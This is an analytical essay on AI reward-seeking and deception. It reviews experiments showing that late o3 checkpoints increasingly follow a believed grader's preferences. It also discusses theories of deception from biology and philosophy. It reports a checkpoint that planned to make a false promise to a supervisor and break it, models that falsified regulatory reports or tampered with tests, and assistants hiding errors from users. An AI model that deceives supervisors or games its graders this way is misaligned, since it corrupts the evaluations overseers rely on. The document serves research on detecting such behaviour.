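An exploit alone, however often it appears, can't show whether a model has a selected habit or a representation of its grader. The documents separate the two explanations because they add information about the grader without adding any reward. Neither copy ever scored higher for writing comprehensions after reading them. A news article about graders wouldn't change a habit like "in this kind of task, write a loop" unless it changed the model in some unintended way. If the two copies behave differently depending on who the documents say holds which preference, the model must be connecting what it read about the grader to its choice of action.

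Ofria's organisms also responded to cues in a test, but they could respond to new cues only after further mutation and selection. Højmark and colleagues' models could act on a fact about the grader after only reading it, much as the ravens applied what they had learned about the peephole to a new situation.

A large gap still does not prove that reasoning about the grader produced any particular exploit, because the same network could track its grader in some tasks and rely on rote tricks in others. Højmark and colleagues also make the reverse point, that a model can habitually skip difficult tests without considering what is scoring it.

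### How the gap grew during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four *checkpoints* (saved copies of the network) from early to late in a single o3 training run. OpenAI designed this run to improve the model's capabilities and gave these copies no safety training, so none of them is the publicly released o3.

The researchers tested three features of coding style, adding the choice between single and double quotation marks and the choice between handling errors gracefully and letting the program fail. They used four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control, because a fictional "Digital Code Clarity Act" should have little bearing on how a model writes code. Four parties make six pairs, so they needed 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of feature, pair and direction. They ran each copy on 14 sets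 of coding tasks.

The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints in every pair that included the grader. In the other pairs, such as users against leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The growth was large on short Python problems, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on a set of ethical dilemmas and on longer programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues say they do not know why it differed between tasks.

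The flat results for the other pairs make it unlikely that training had simply made the model more responsive to authority in general. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that training had only improved the model's memory of the documents. If an early checkpoint already favoured the grader but failed to remember the documents while working, better memory alone would have widened the gap in the grader's favour, with little effect on pairs where the model had no preference. Højmark and colleagues examined this possibility separately, along with the longer reasoning of later checkpoints, and concluded that neither adequately explained the trend.

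They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the two preferences are swapped. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, over about 300 attempts per condition.

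| Checkpoint | Learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Learned that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to this 87 per cent rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not make it much less honest. Nearly all the change came from the other condition, where learning that the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its promise. This is what one would expect from a model that already assumed its grader rewarded only finished tasks.

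Both sets of documents discuss honesty at length, and that alone seems to have made the early checkpoint more honest, since its rate of breaking promises fell well below its starting level in both conditions. The late checkpoint was given just as much text about honesty, but it kept breaking promises if it had learned that the leadership, rather than the grader, preferred honesty.

In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues say they picked for illustration, the late checkpoint writes that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considers whether it is in a test of honesty and concludes that it isn't, because an honest answer would fail the unit tests. It then plans to make the promise and break it, and calls this "explicit deception". The transcript and the experiment support each other, because the transcript contains reasoning about the grader and the comparison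 between the copies shows that beliefs about the grader affect what this checkpoint does.

In a second test, the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying regulatory reports. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

### Checks on models with known preferences

Nobody knows in advance how strongly o3 is inclined to please its grader, so the method also needed a test with a known answer. Højmark and colleagues took gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method always identified the party that each version had been trained to please. When it compared the grader with users, for example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points.

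On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had moved towards users. That seems plausible, but it also means the change in a gap is easier to trust than its absolute size. The documents about one party may be more believable than those about another, which would bias every gap in the same direction but wouldn't explain why a gap grew during training.

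A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to tamper with their tests. The documents about graders never mentioned tampering. The average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions was 86 points in the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the trained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply.

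These results suggest that a model that learns to cheat on its tests can also start to give more weight to its grader's preferences on matters unrelated to cheating. Learning a trick for passing unit tests would not by itself lead a model to adopt the grader's preferences about lists.

### How far the o3 result extends

The evidence for growth comes from one training run of one family of models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3 and did not reproduce the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically marked tasks.

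Olmo may really have no such tendency. But Højmark and colleagues warn that they had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and that a null result on a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that it didn't absorb the documents. Even their own models did not always recall the documents during complicated tasks. vigji has published the code, documents and outputs, so other researchers can investigate which explanation is right. For now, the failure is a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning on marked tasks always has the effect it had on o3.

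Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the altered models with the originals across a broad range of unrelated prompts, which would have been the most direct check.

Anthropic avoided relying on fictional documents by intervening inside the network. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 had distinct internal representations for environments that were easier or harder to exploit, and that the distinction grew during training. When researchers altered the model's activations to counteract its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This experiment does not test the grader's influence against anyone else's, but it also shows that a representation of the grader affects behaviour.

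Most of the tasks in the o3 study were short and fairly simple, so the results may not apply to long, complex work. Evidence from outside the study is less controlled. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR found that the model tried to get information about a task's hidden tests. METR also detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

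Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not show *why* a model follows its grader. The model might pursue approval for its own sake, or to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding further changes to itself. The definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that pursuing high reward on the current task is only one possible motivation, and that several similar ones are at least about as plausible.

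### How selection could favour learners that model their graders

o3's training on graded tasks did not have to reward correct beliefs about the grader. It strengthened outputs that scored well, as training did for the robot hand, which probably learned only a habit. Why might the same kind of process produce a habit in one learner and a model of the evaluator in another?

The trait that spreads in the Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues applied to reinforcement learning, can be a way of thinking. If a model sometimes considers what its grader wants before it answers, and those answers score better, training will make that kind of reasoning more common. The robot hand could hardly have developed this reasoning, because its random movements included no thoughts about judges. A language model is trained on a lot of text about exams and grading, so some of its early attempts may already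 include such reasoning.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

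A standard equation from population genetics, the *replicator equation*, helps to explain why. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of a model's attempts have some trait, and that those attempts score $d$ more on average than the rest. In the simplest case, the trait spreads at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,d\,p\,(1-p),$$

where $k$ depends on how fast the model learns. A trait with a constant advantage therefore has its odds multiplied by the same factor at every step of training.

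An example with invented numbers illustrates why the variety of training environments matters. Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps, and each step on which a behaviour helps multiplies its odds relative to ordinary attempts by 1.01. At the start, 1 per cent of attempts in each environment use a local trick that works only there. Another 0.01 per cent begin by working out what the grader rewards, which helps in every environment. With a single environment, both behaviours help on all 1,000 steps, so the trick stays 100 times as common as reasoning about the grader and ends up in more than 98 per cent of attempts.

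With 100 environments, each local trick is reinforced for only 10 training steps and has little time to become more common. Reasoning about the grader is still reinforced for all 1,000 steps, because practice in one environment strengthens it in the others, and it eventually appears in about two thirds of attempts. The total amount of training is the same in both cases.

The example unrealistically assumes that this reasoning transfers perfectly from one environment to the next. The assumption matters a great deal, because with perfect transfer, two environments would be enough for the reasoning to overtake the tricks. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer such reasoning is at first, the more variety it needs to dominate, and the boundary beyond which it dominates is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

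Researchers have tested parts of this argument. Van der Weij and colleagues report checking their framework on several training pipelines. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a replicator equation to predict how a language model's behaviours would change during reinforcement learning. The model's developers fitted the learning constant to a single run and compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 runs. They found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict its later frequency, but that predictions were more accurate when they also accounted for how much the reward favoured the behaviour. They then used these predictions to suppress behaviours such as overuse of templates and unnecessary formatting, which are very different from reasoning about a grader.

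The link between variety in training and reward-seeking is still a prediction. The o3 study followed one run over time and didn't compare more varied with less varied training, so the rising gap it found is consistent with the prediction but doesn't test it. Comparing Olmo with o3 wouldn't test it either, because the two models differ in too many other ways. A direct test would be to train copies of one model for the same number of steps, some on a few environments and some on many, and measure the grader gap in each.

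Variety in the training environments also favours other strategies that work everywhere, including honestly trying to do what the user wants. Where the grader rewards exactly that, an honest model and a reward-seeking one produce the same outputs and get the same scores, so selection favours neither. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader makes mistakes. If the grader's scores departed from what the user wanted in 2 of the 100 invented environments, reward-seeking would have an advantage for only 20 of the 1,000 steps, and its odds relative to honesty would grow by a factor of about 1.2. Variety would help both strategies displace tricks that work in only some environments, but which became more common would depend mostly on how common each was at the start and how many environments had a blind spot to exploit.

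## Which of these cases are deception

The late checkpoint of o3 planned in its reasoning to make a promise and break it, and called this "explicit deception". Few people would object to that word. Many people also use it for the robot hand, which probably represented nothing about the people who misjudged it. Every account of deception requires a victim who is misled, but the accounts disagree about what has to connect the deceiver to the victim's mistake.

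### False beliefs in pursuit of something else

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of examples and risks, gives the broadest definition. It counts a system as deceptive when the system systematically causes false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. The system needs no beliefs or goals of its own, as long as its behaviour regularly produces false beliefs for a reason connected with what its training rewarded.

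Park and colleagues' best argument is that AI systems that regularly mislead people pose a risk we have to deal with before philosophers agree on whether such systems have beliefs and desires. They therefore ask whether we would call the behaviour deceptive if a person did it. They add that their definition works on most views of what a language model is. If a model only plays roles, it can learn to play deceptive ones. If it only predicts the next word, some of its predictions will still leave readers with false beliefs, and researchers can measure how often.

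They apply the definition to two of the cases here and count both as deceptive. They include the robot hand even though they say the AI was not "explicitly aware of the human evaluator". They describe Ofria's digital organisms as cheating a safety test, which is misleading because Ofria's filter was meant to hold replication rates constant in an experiment and had nothing to do with safety.

The hand is hard to compare with a person. Someone who held a hand in front of a ball to fool a camera would know where the camera was and what it showed. That knowledge is a large part of why we would call the person deceptive, and the hand seems to lack it.

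The definition is also broad enough to include language models that repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Park and colleagues count these models because training rewarded them for predicting text and not for being right. A person who had picked up the same myth would simply be mistaken. Park and colleagues accept that such cases are less clear than strategic deception, but include them because the risks are similar.

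A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), narrows the definition to false beliefs that secure "self-beneficial outcomes". It's hard to say what would benefit a robot hand, because its policy never receives the reward. But the hovering persisted because of the judges' mistake, and biologists have built an account of deception around behavior that persists because of another's mistake.

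### The weed that came to look like rice

Biologists need a concept of deception that applies to animals with few if any intentions. Female *Photuris* fireflies, for example, copy the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. The standard definition in biology requires a misleading signal that benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms made the first part precise, as Artiga and Paternotte (2017) explain in *Deception*. The information that a signal $m$ carries about a state of the world $q$ is

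$$I(m,q) = \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid m)}{P(q)}.$$

A signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. An untrained hand might, in 100 attempts, grasp the object twice, fake a grasp ten times and visibly miss 88 times. Only 2 of the 12 clips that look like a grasp show a real one. The look of a grasp therefore raises the probability of a real one from 0.02 to about 0.17 (3.1 bits of information). When the clip shows a fake, this is misinformation. If training continues until nearly every attempt is a fake and none is a visible miss, every clip looks like a grasp, so the look no longer changes any probability and, by this measure, carries no misinformation. The judges are as wrong as before, but the measure doesn't capture their error because it is calculated from how often real grasps occur, not from what the judges believe.

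Artiga and Paternotte also object to the standard definition because many deceivers, such as insects that look like twigs, don't send signals. Nor, they argue, does deception have to benefit the deceiver or harm the deceived, since a white lie can help the person who hears it. They instead define deception by *function*, meaning the effect that explains why a trait exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. On this view, a trait is deceptive if its function is to misinform. This separates deception from error. A monkey that gives an alarm call by mistake misinforms its group, but monkeys give alarm calls because the calls are right often enough.

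The revised version in *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) requires the victim to end up representing something false because the trait partly copies something else. For example, a stick insect makes a bird's visual system register a twig. Hiding the truth without causing a false representation is not enough. "Representation" here means any state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate, so a moth can be a victim. Functions can also come from a speaker's intentions, so the same definition covers human lies.

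Barnyard grass, a common weed, is a good test of the account because its victims were people and it cannot have known anything about them. Farmers in Asia traditionally weeded rice paddies by hand, pulling up whatever looked different from the rice. Most barnyard grass sprawls along the ground and has red stems, but one form grows upright with green stems, like rice. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and in China sequenced the genomes of both forms, according to the university's report *Hiding in plain sight*. They found that the rice-like form emerged around 1,000 years ago, when the population around the Yangtze was growing fast and demand for rice was high.

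The genomes show that the rice-like plants descend from ordinary barnyard grass and passed through a *bottleneck*, a period when few plants left descendants. The genomes also show signs of selection in regions containing 87 genes that probably affect the plant's shape. One of these, *LAZY1*, controls how far the shoots lean outwards.

Biologists call this *Vavilovian mimicry*, after the Russian plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, a post by a researcher who has collected the weed, suggests that it may be the only kind of mimicry in which a human is fooled. In *Vavilovian Mimicry*, McElroy writes that it requires a crop, a weed that copies it, and an "operator" (a person, animal or machine) that tells them apart.

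On the functional account, the weed's appearance and the hand's hovering are both clearly deceptive. The weed's green stems and upright growth became common in paddies because farmers mistook the plants for rice, and training kept the hovering because judges mistook it for grasping. Artiga and Paternotte write about evolution and human intentions, not training by reward, but trial-and-error learning is a form of selection, so applying their account to it is only a small extension.

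Oddly, this means that the hand's first convincing hover was not deceptive, because it happened by accident and the judges simply made an error. After a thousand hovers, the same movement counts as deceptive because of how the hand came to make it.

### What the deceiver was trying to do

The traditional view is that deceiving someone means *intending* to mislead them. To apply this to machines, researchers need a way to tell what a machine intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that outcome is guaranteed. For example, if Alice waters her plants to make them grow, she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Side effects don't count as intended under this test. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire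 destroys Alice's car. He would skip the fire if the insurer paid him anyway, but not if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise a definition of deception that Ward developed with three other researchers. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. Here, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false.

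Their example is a game between a defender, who is strong nine times in ten, and an opponent who wants to attack only the weak. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for doing what suits it, which is standing firm if strong and retreating if weak. The opponent attacks only defenders that retreat, so a weak defender gets 2 points for standing firm and 1 for retreating. If it were safe from attack either way, it would retreat, because it would then get 3 points instead of 2. It therefore stands firm to prevent the attack. This is deception because the opponent acts as if the weak defender were strong, which the defender itself does not believe.

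To apply the test to a trained system, an experimenter guarantees the outcome the system might be pursuing and checks whether its behavior changes. Ward and colleagues describe a program for the video game CoinRun that was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end of the level, so it had not been running there just to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it could get the coin at the start.

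With language models, the experimenter usually has to secure the outcome by telling the model that it already holds, and this can affect the model's behaviour in other ways. GPT-4 translated a French text with instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest more plausible explanations, for example that the extra sentence made the model recognise what the text was about.

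AI safety researchers often also distinguish Goodhart deception from consequentialist deception. *Goodhart deception* is any strategy that wins reward during training by tricking the evaluator, whether or not the system has aims of its own. It is named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Consequentialist deception* is deception that the system plans. In the version that worries people most, a system acquires a goal that its developers didn't choose, behaves well in training to avoid being changed, and pursues that goal later. The argument for the distinction is that people correctly point out that current systems trick their evaluators, but then infer from this that those systems may be scheming. Some researchers doubt that the distinction will stay clear, since a real system might combine tricks selected by training with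 some planning.

### The accounts applied to the cases

| Case | False beliefs in pursuit of something else | Selected because it misleads | Intended | Goodhart or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Yes | Yes | Not by the trained policy | Goodhart |
| Organisms that stopped copying when tested | Only if a filter can have beliefs | Yes, if the filter's reading is a representation | No | Goodhart |
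| Hidden signal in the translated map | Doubtful | No, it only hides | Not by the trained network | Goodhart at most |
| Software assistant that hides errors | Yes | Depends on what counts as a false representation | The model leaves this open | Goodhart, possibly also planned |
| Language models with hurried judges | Yes | Partly | Untested | Goodhart, as far as anyone knows |
| Booking assistant trained on approval | Yes | Yes for false confirmations | Untested | Goodhart, with hints of planning |
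| o3's broken promises | Yes | Yes, if its plan supplies the function | Probably | Planned, with no sign of a hidden long-term goal |

Whether the robot hand belongs in the "intended" column depends on what counts as the agent. If the judges became certain to approve every clip after training, the policy would still hover, because it cannot detect the change. By that standard, it did not intend their approval. But if the same change came before training, every movement would score equally well, and training would not favour hovering. The training process and the policy, taken together, therefore pass the test. Kenton and colleagues, whose work Ward and colleagues build on, would call the training process the agent here.

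That boundary is too broad, however. The rice-like weed has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the main rice-growing region of the United States. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the genome study, speculates that this is because American farmers rely on machines and don't pick out weeds by eye. If he is right, selection no longer produced the resemblance to rice where it stopped helping the weed survive. Natural selection would then pass the intention test by the same reasoning as the hand's training, but nobody thinks natural selection intended to fool farmers. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural test can be used to ascribe intentions to anything that adapts, and they think the test is more suitable the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

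The hand's hovering is therefore best described as deceptive in the way a stick insect's shape is, without any intent to deceive. In the study of animals, the psychologist Robert Mitchell divided deception into four levels, summarised in *Catch me if you can*, a study of mice whose dodging suggests intentional deception. From lowest to highest, the levels are a fixed trait, such as a flower's resemblance to an insect; an inborn response to a particular stimulus; behaviour learned through reward; and behaviour meant to deceive. The weed belongs at the first level and Ofria's halting organisms at the second. The hand belongs at the third because it learned through reward. At that level, an animal wants the result of its behaviour but doesn't intend to mislead.

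The organisms are a harder case than Park and colleagues allow, because it is unclear who was misled. The filter's measurement was accurate, since an organism that stopped copying itself during the test had a speed of zero there. The measurement was wrong only as a prediction of how fast the organism would copy itself elsewhere. The filter may count as representing that speed in the loose sense that Artiga and Paternotte permit, but a filter has no beliefs. Ofria may have believed for a while that his filter was working, but the organisms' evolution did not depend on that belief.

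Whether the translated maps count as deception depends on which of Artiga and Paternotte's two papers we take the definition from. The earlier definition included traits whose function is to stop a victim from learning something, so it would have covered the hidden signal, which had to go undetected by the discriminator. The later definition excludes the signal because it only hid something. The map as a whole did copy real maps and get the discriminator to classify it as real, but the designers had trained the network to produce maps that did this.

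The software assistant in the mathematical model by Lang and colleagues also hides something, but its silent log looks the same as that of an assistant that harmlessly stopped after the driver, which is a kind of mimicry. It is less clear that this produces a *false representation*, because the human in the model only assigns probabilities. A person who gives a hidden failure a 50 per cent chance is not wrong in the same way as someone who is sure the assistant stopped. Artiga and Paternotte mention in a note that raising the probability of something false might have to count as false representation. If it does, the assistant's silence is deceptive. The "yes" in the table's first column also describes what would happen with a real person, because the human in the model and the booking assistant's users are simulated.

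The language models that Wen and colleagues trained fooled people whose errors had not shaped the models' behaviour. In the reading task, training selected arguments that a reward model scored highly, and these also persuaded people. Similarly, a weed that evolved to fool farmers might also fool a visiting botanist, but the botanist's error would not explain its green stems. The reward models had learned from human verdicts, so human error did influence training indirectly, which is why the table has "partly".

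The intention account requires that a deceiver not believe its claim, but does not require it to believe the claim is false. So the missing story text, which made it doubtful that the reading model could have been lying, does not rule out deception. In the sense Sahbane and colleagues use, a system does not believe an answer if it would argue for it in the same way whatever the story said. It is still unclear whether the model intended to influence its judges. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that its judge had already decided in its favour and checking whether it stopped inventing evidence.

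When the booking assistant told users that a failed booking had succeeded, it copied what an honest assistant would write after a real success, and simulated users rewarded it for that. When it changed the subject instead, it was mostly hiding the truth. The study's scratchpads contained some hints of planning, but the model had not done this reasoning during training.

o3 is the clearest case of intention, but the supervisor was the one it stood to mislead, not the grader. It had reason to think the grader wanted the task finished, and it made a false promise in order to finish it. In this case, reasoning about an evaluator led to deceiving someone else. The experiment is close to the test that Ward and colleagues propose, though not the same, since the experimenters changed what o3 believed the grader wanted and did not guarantee its approval. The plan concerned only the task at hand, so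 it is not evidence of the long-term scheming that the stricter sense of "consequentialist deception" describes.

### Where the information came from

The disagreements in the table largely follow from how each learner got its information about the blind spot. For the robot hand, GenProg's programs and the hidden signal in the maps, that information came through the scores, and the finished learner needed only the behaviour that scored well because of the blind spot.

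Ofria's halting organisms and the therapy chatbot also responded to a cue. A cue indicates when to use an exploit, but the learner must also benefit from using it. The organisms benefited by surviving, and the chatbot by getting better ratings from users. The booking assistant's instructions described its blind spot, but it may not have used them.

o3 is the only one of these learners for which there is good evidence that the information passed through a representation of the grader. A learner like this can exploit a blind spot that it has only read about, which the hand could never have done.

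### Must a deceiver model its victim?

If one argument is right, a policy that misleads its evaluators reliably for long enough is probably modelling them, which would make the hand's case more worrying than it looks. The argument starts from the fact that tricks stop working. A poker player who always acts confident with bad cards will fool an opponent once or twice, but then the opponent notices and the player needs a new trick. A player who relies on vaguer hunches can succeed for longer, but the opponent can still notice losing and change strategy. A player who can predict how the opponent will react, including when the opponent will become suspicious, can change tricks in time. So a deceiver that keeps succeeding against a victim who learns, and who gets information from elsewhere, must contain a model of that victim.

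The argument works for the situation it describes, but most of the evaluators here, such as GenProg's tests, didn't learn, and the hand's judges had no other view to learn from. Selection can fit a trick to such an evaluator one scored attempt at a time.

A learner can build a convincing fake by trial and error if the judge's scores reward partial success. To take invented numbers, suppose a fake fools a judge completely only if 20 details are right, and each detail can take one of two forms. A single blind guess has about one chance in a million of getting them all right. But if the score rises with each correct detail, the learner can change one detail at a time and keep each change that raises the score. It will have all 20 right after a first attempt and 20 more. The finished fake fits the judge so well that it seems to have been designed with the judge in mind, but the learner got its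 information about the judge from 21 scores and kept only the fake.

Barnyard grass did much the same over hundreds of generations, with farmers as the evaluators. The 2025 survey describes deception as arising once a system has enough capability and incentive, but the barnyard grass case suggests that deception produced by selection requires very little capability.

Even a victim who learns doesn't always force the deceiver to model them. In poker, a player who bets an amount equal to the pot can bluff with one bet in three. If $b$ is the share of bets that are bluffs, an opponent who calls stands to win two pots or lose one, for an average of

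$$2b - (1-b) = 3b - 1,$$

which is zero when $b$ is one third. The opponent gains nothing by calling, even if they know the exact rate. A program could follow this rule against anybody, and Park and colleagues do count the bluffs of a poker program, Pluribus, as deception. Ofria's later organisms got past his filter with a similar use of randomness.

The reply holds only if the learner gets many scored attempts and partial fakes earn partial credit. If the judge in the example rejects everything with fewer than 20 correct details, trial and error is no better than guessing. Trial and error also doesn't prepare the learner for an unfamiliar evaluator. Suppose a new judge cares about the same 20 details but prefers the opposite form for half of them. The old fake now has only 10 right, and the learner needs another round of scored attempts to recover. If it gets one attempt and succeeds, either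 the new judge shares the old one's weaknesses or the learner had information from somewhere other than its scores.

The speed of a change matters for the same reason. If a learner changes its trick before any new scores arrive, and its training never included a similar change, the best explanation is that it has a model of the evaluator. None of the reports on the robot hand, the organisms or the translated maps describes such a change.

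### Strong models and weaker supervisors

The same reasoning applies when developers train a strong model on judgments from a weaker supervisor, such as a person without the relevant expertise or a smaller model. They increasingly have to do this as AI systems improve. Suppose the strong model ends up accurate wherever the supervisor can check its answers, and makes most of its mistakes where the supervisor cannot. One might naturally suspect that the model knows which mistakes its supervisor will miss.

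But selection alone would produce this pattern. In an invented example, the supervisor can check 800 of 1,000 questions. Before training, the model gets 30 per cent of each group wrong, which is 240 errors on the checkable questions and 60 on the rest. Training removes nine tenths of the errors that the supervisor can detect and none of the others, leaving 24 errors on the checkable questions and 60 on the rest. The share of errors that the supervisor cannot check has risen from 20 per cent to 71 per cent, although the model has done nothing strategic and has not got worse at anything. If convincing wrong answers are easier to produce than right ones, as hovering was easier than grasping, errors on the uncheckable questions could even rise above 60.

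A strategic model would produce the same pattern, since it would avoid mistakes that evaluators could detect. If strategy would produce the pattern 95 per cent of the time, and selection without strategy would produce it 90 per cent of the time, then observing it multiplies the odds in favour of strategy by $0.95/0.90$, or about 1.06. The pattern should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of how likely strategy is.

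In an intermediate case, a model trained on a supervisor's labels may learn to predict those labels, including the mistakes. It would then model the supervisor without aiming to mislead it. Finding a representation of the supervisor inside the model would therefore not by itself show that the model uses it to deceive.

A more informative test would be to tell the model, without retraining it, that a supervisor with different abilities will judge its answers. If its errors then shifted toward mistakes the new supervisor would miss, the shift would be hard to explain by selection alone, unless training had rewarded the model for adjusting to such descriptions.

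### Whether the word matters

Some researchers would say that focusing on definitions misses the point, because an evaluator that approves a fake has made a wrong decision whatever was going on inside the learner. Park and colleagues write that definitional debates "will provide little comfort" if AI systems spread false beliefs and undermine trust. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses Park and colleagues' definition and argues that a model that deceives its evaluators worsens many serious risks besides the risk of losing control of it. That seems right, because developers rely on evaluations to find out about those risks.

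This view is correct about whether to trust a score, since the hand's score was worthless whether training had selected the trick or the system had planned it. But the difference matters a great deal when deciding what to do next. Adding white lines to the screen is a sensible remedy for a selected trick that depends on judges who can't see depth. A system that plans around its judges may find out about the lines and look for something else the judges can't see.

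Park and colleagues suggest that "AI lie detectors", which compare a system's statements with its internal representation of the truth, could help with both strategic deception and sycophancy. Such a detector might have caught o3's false promise, but it would find nothing in a hand that does not represent the difference between hovering and grasping.
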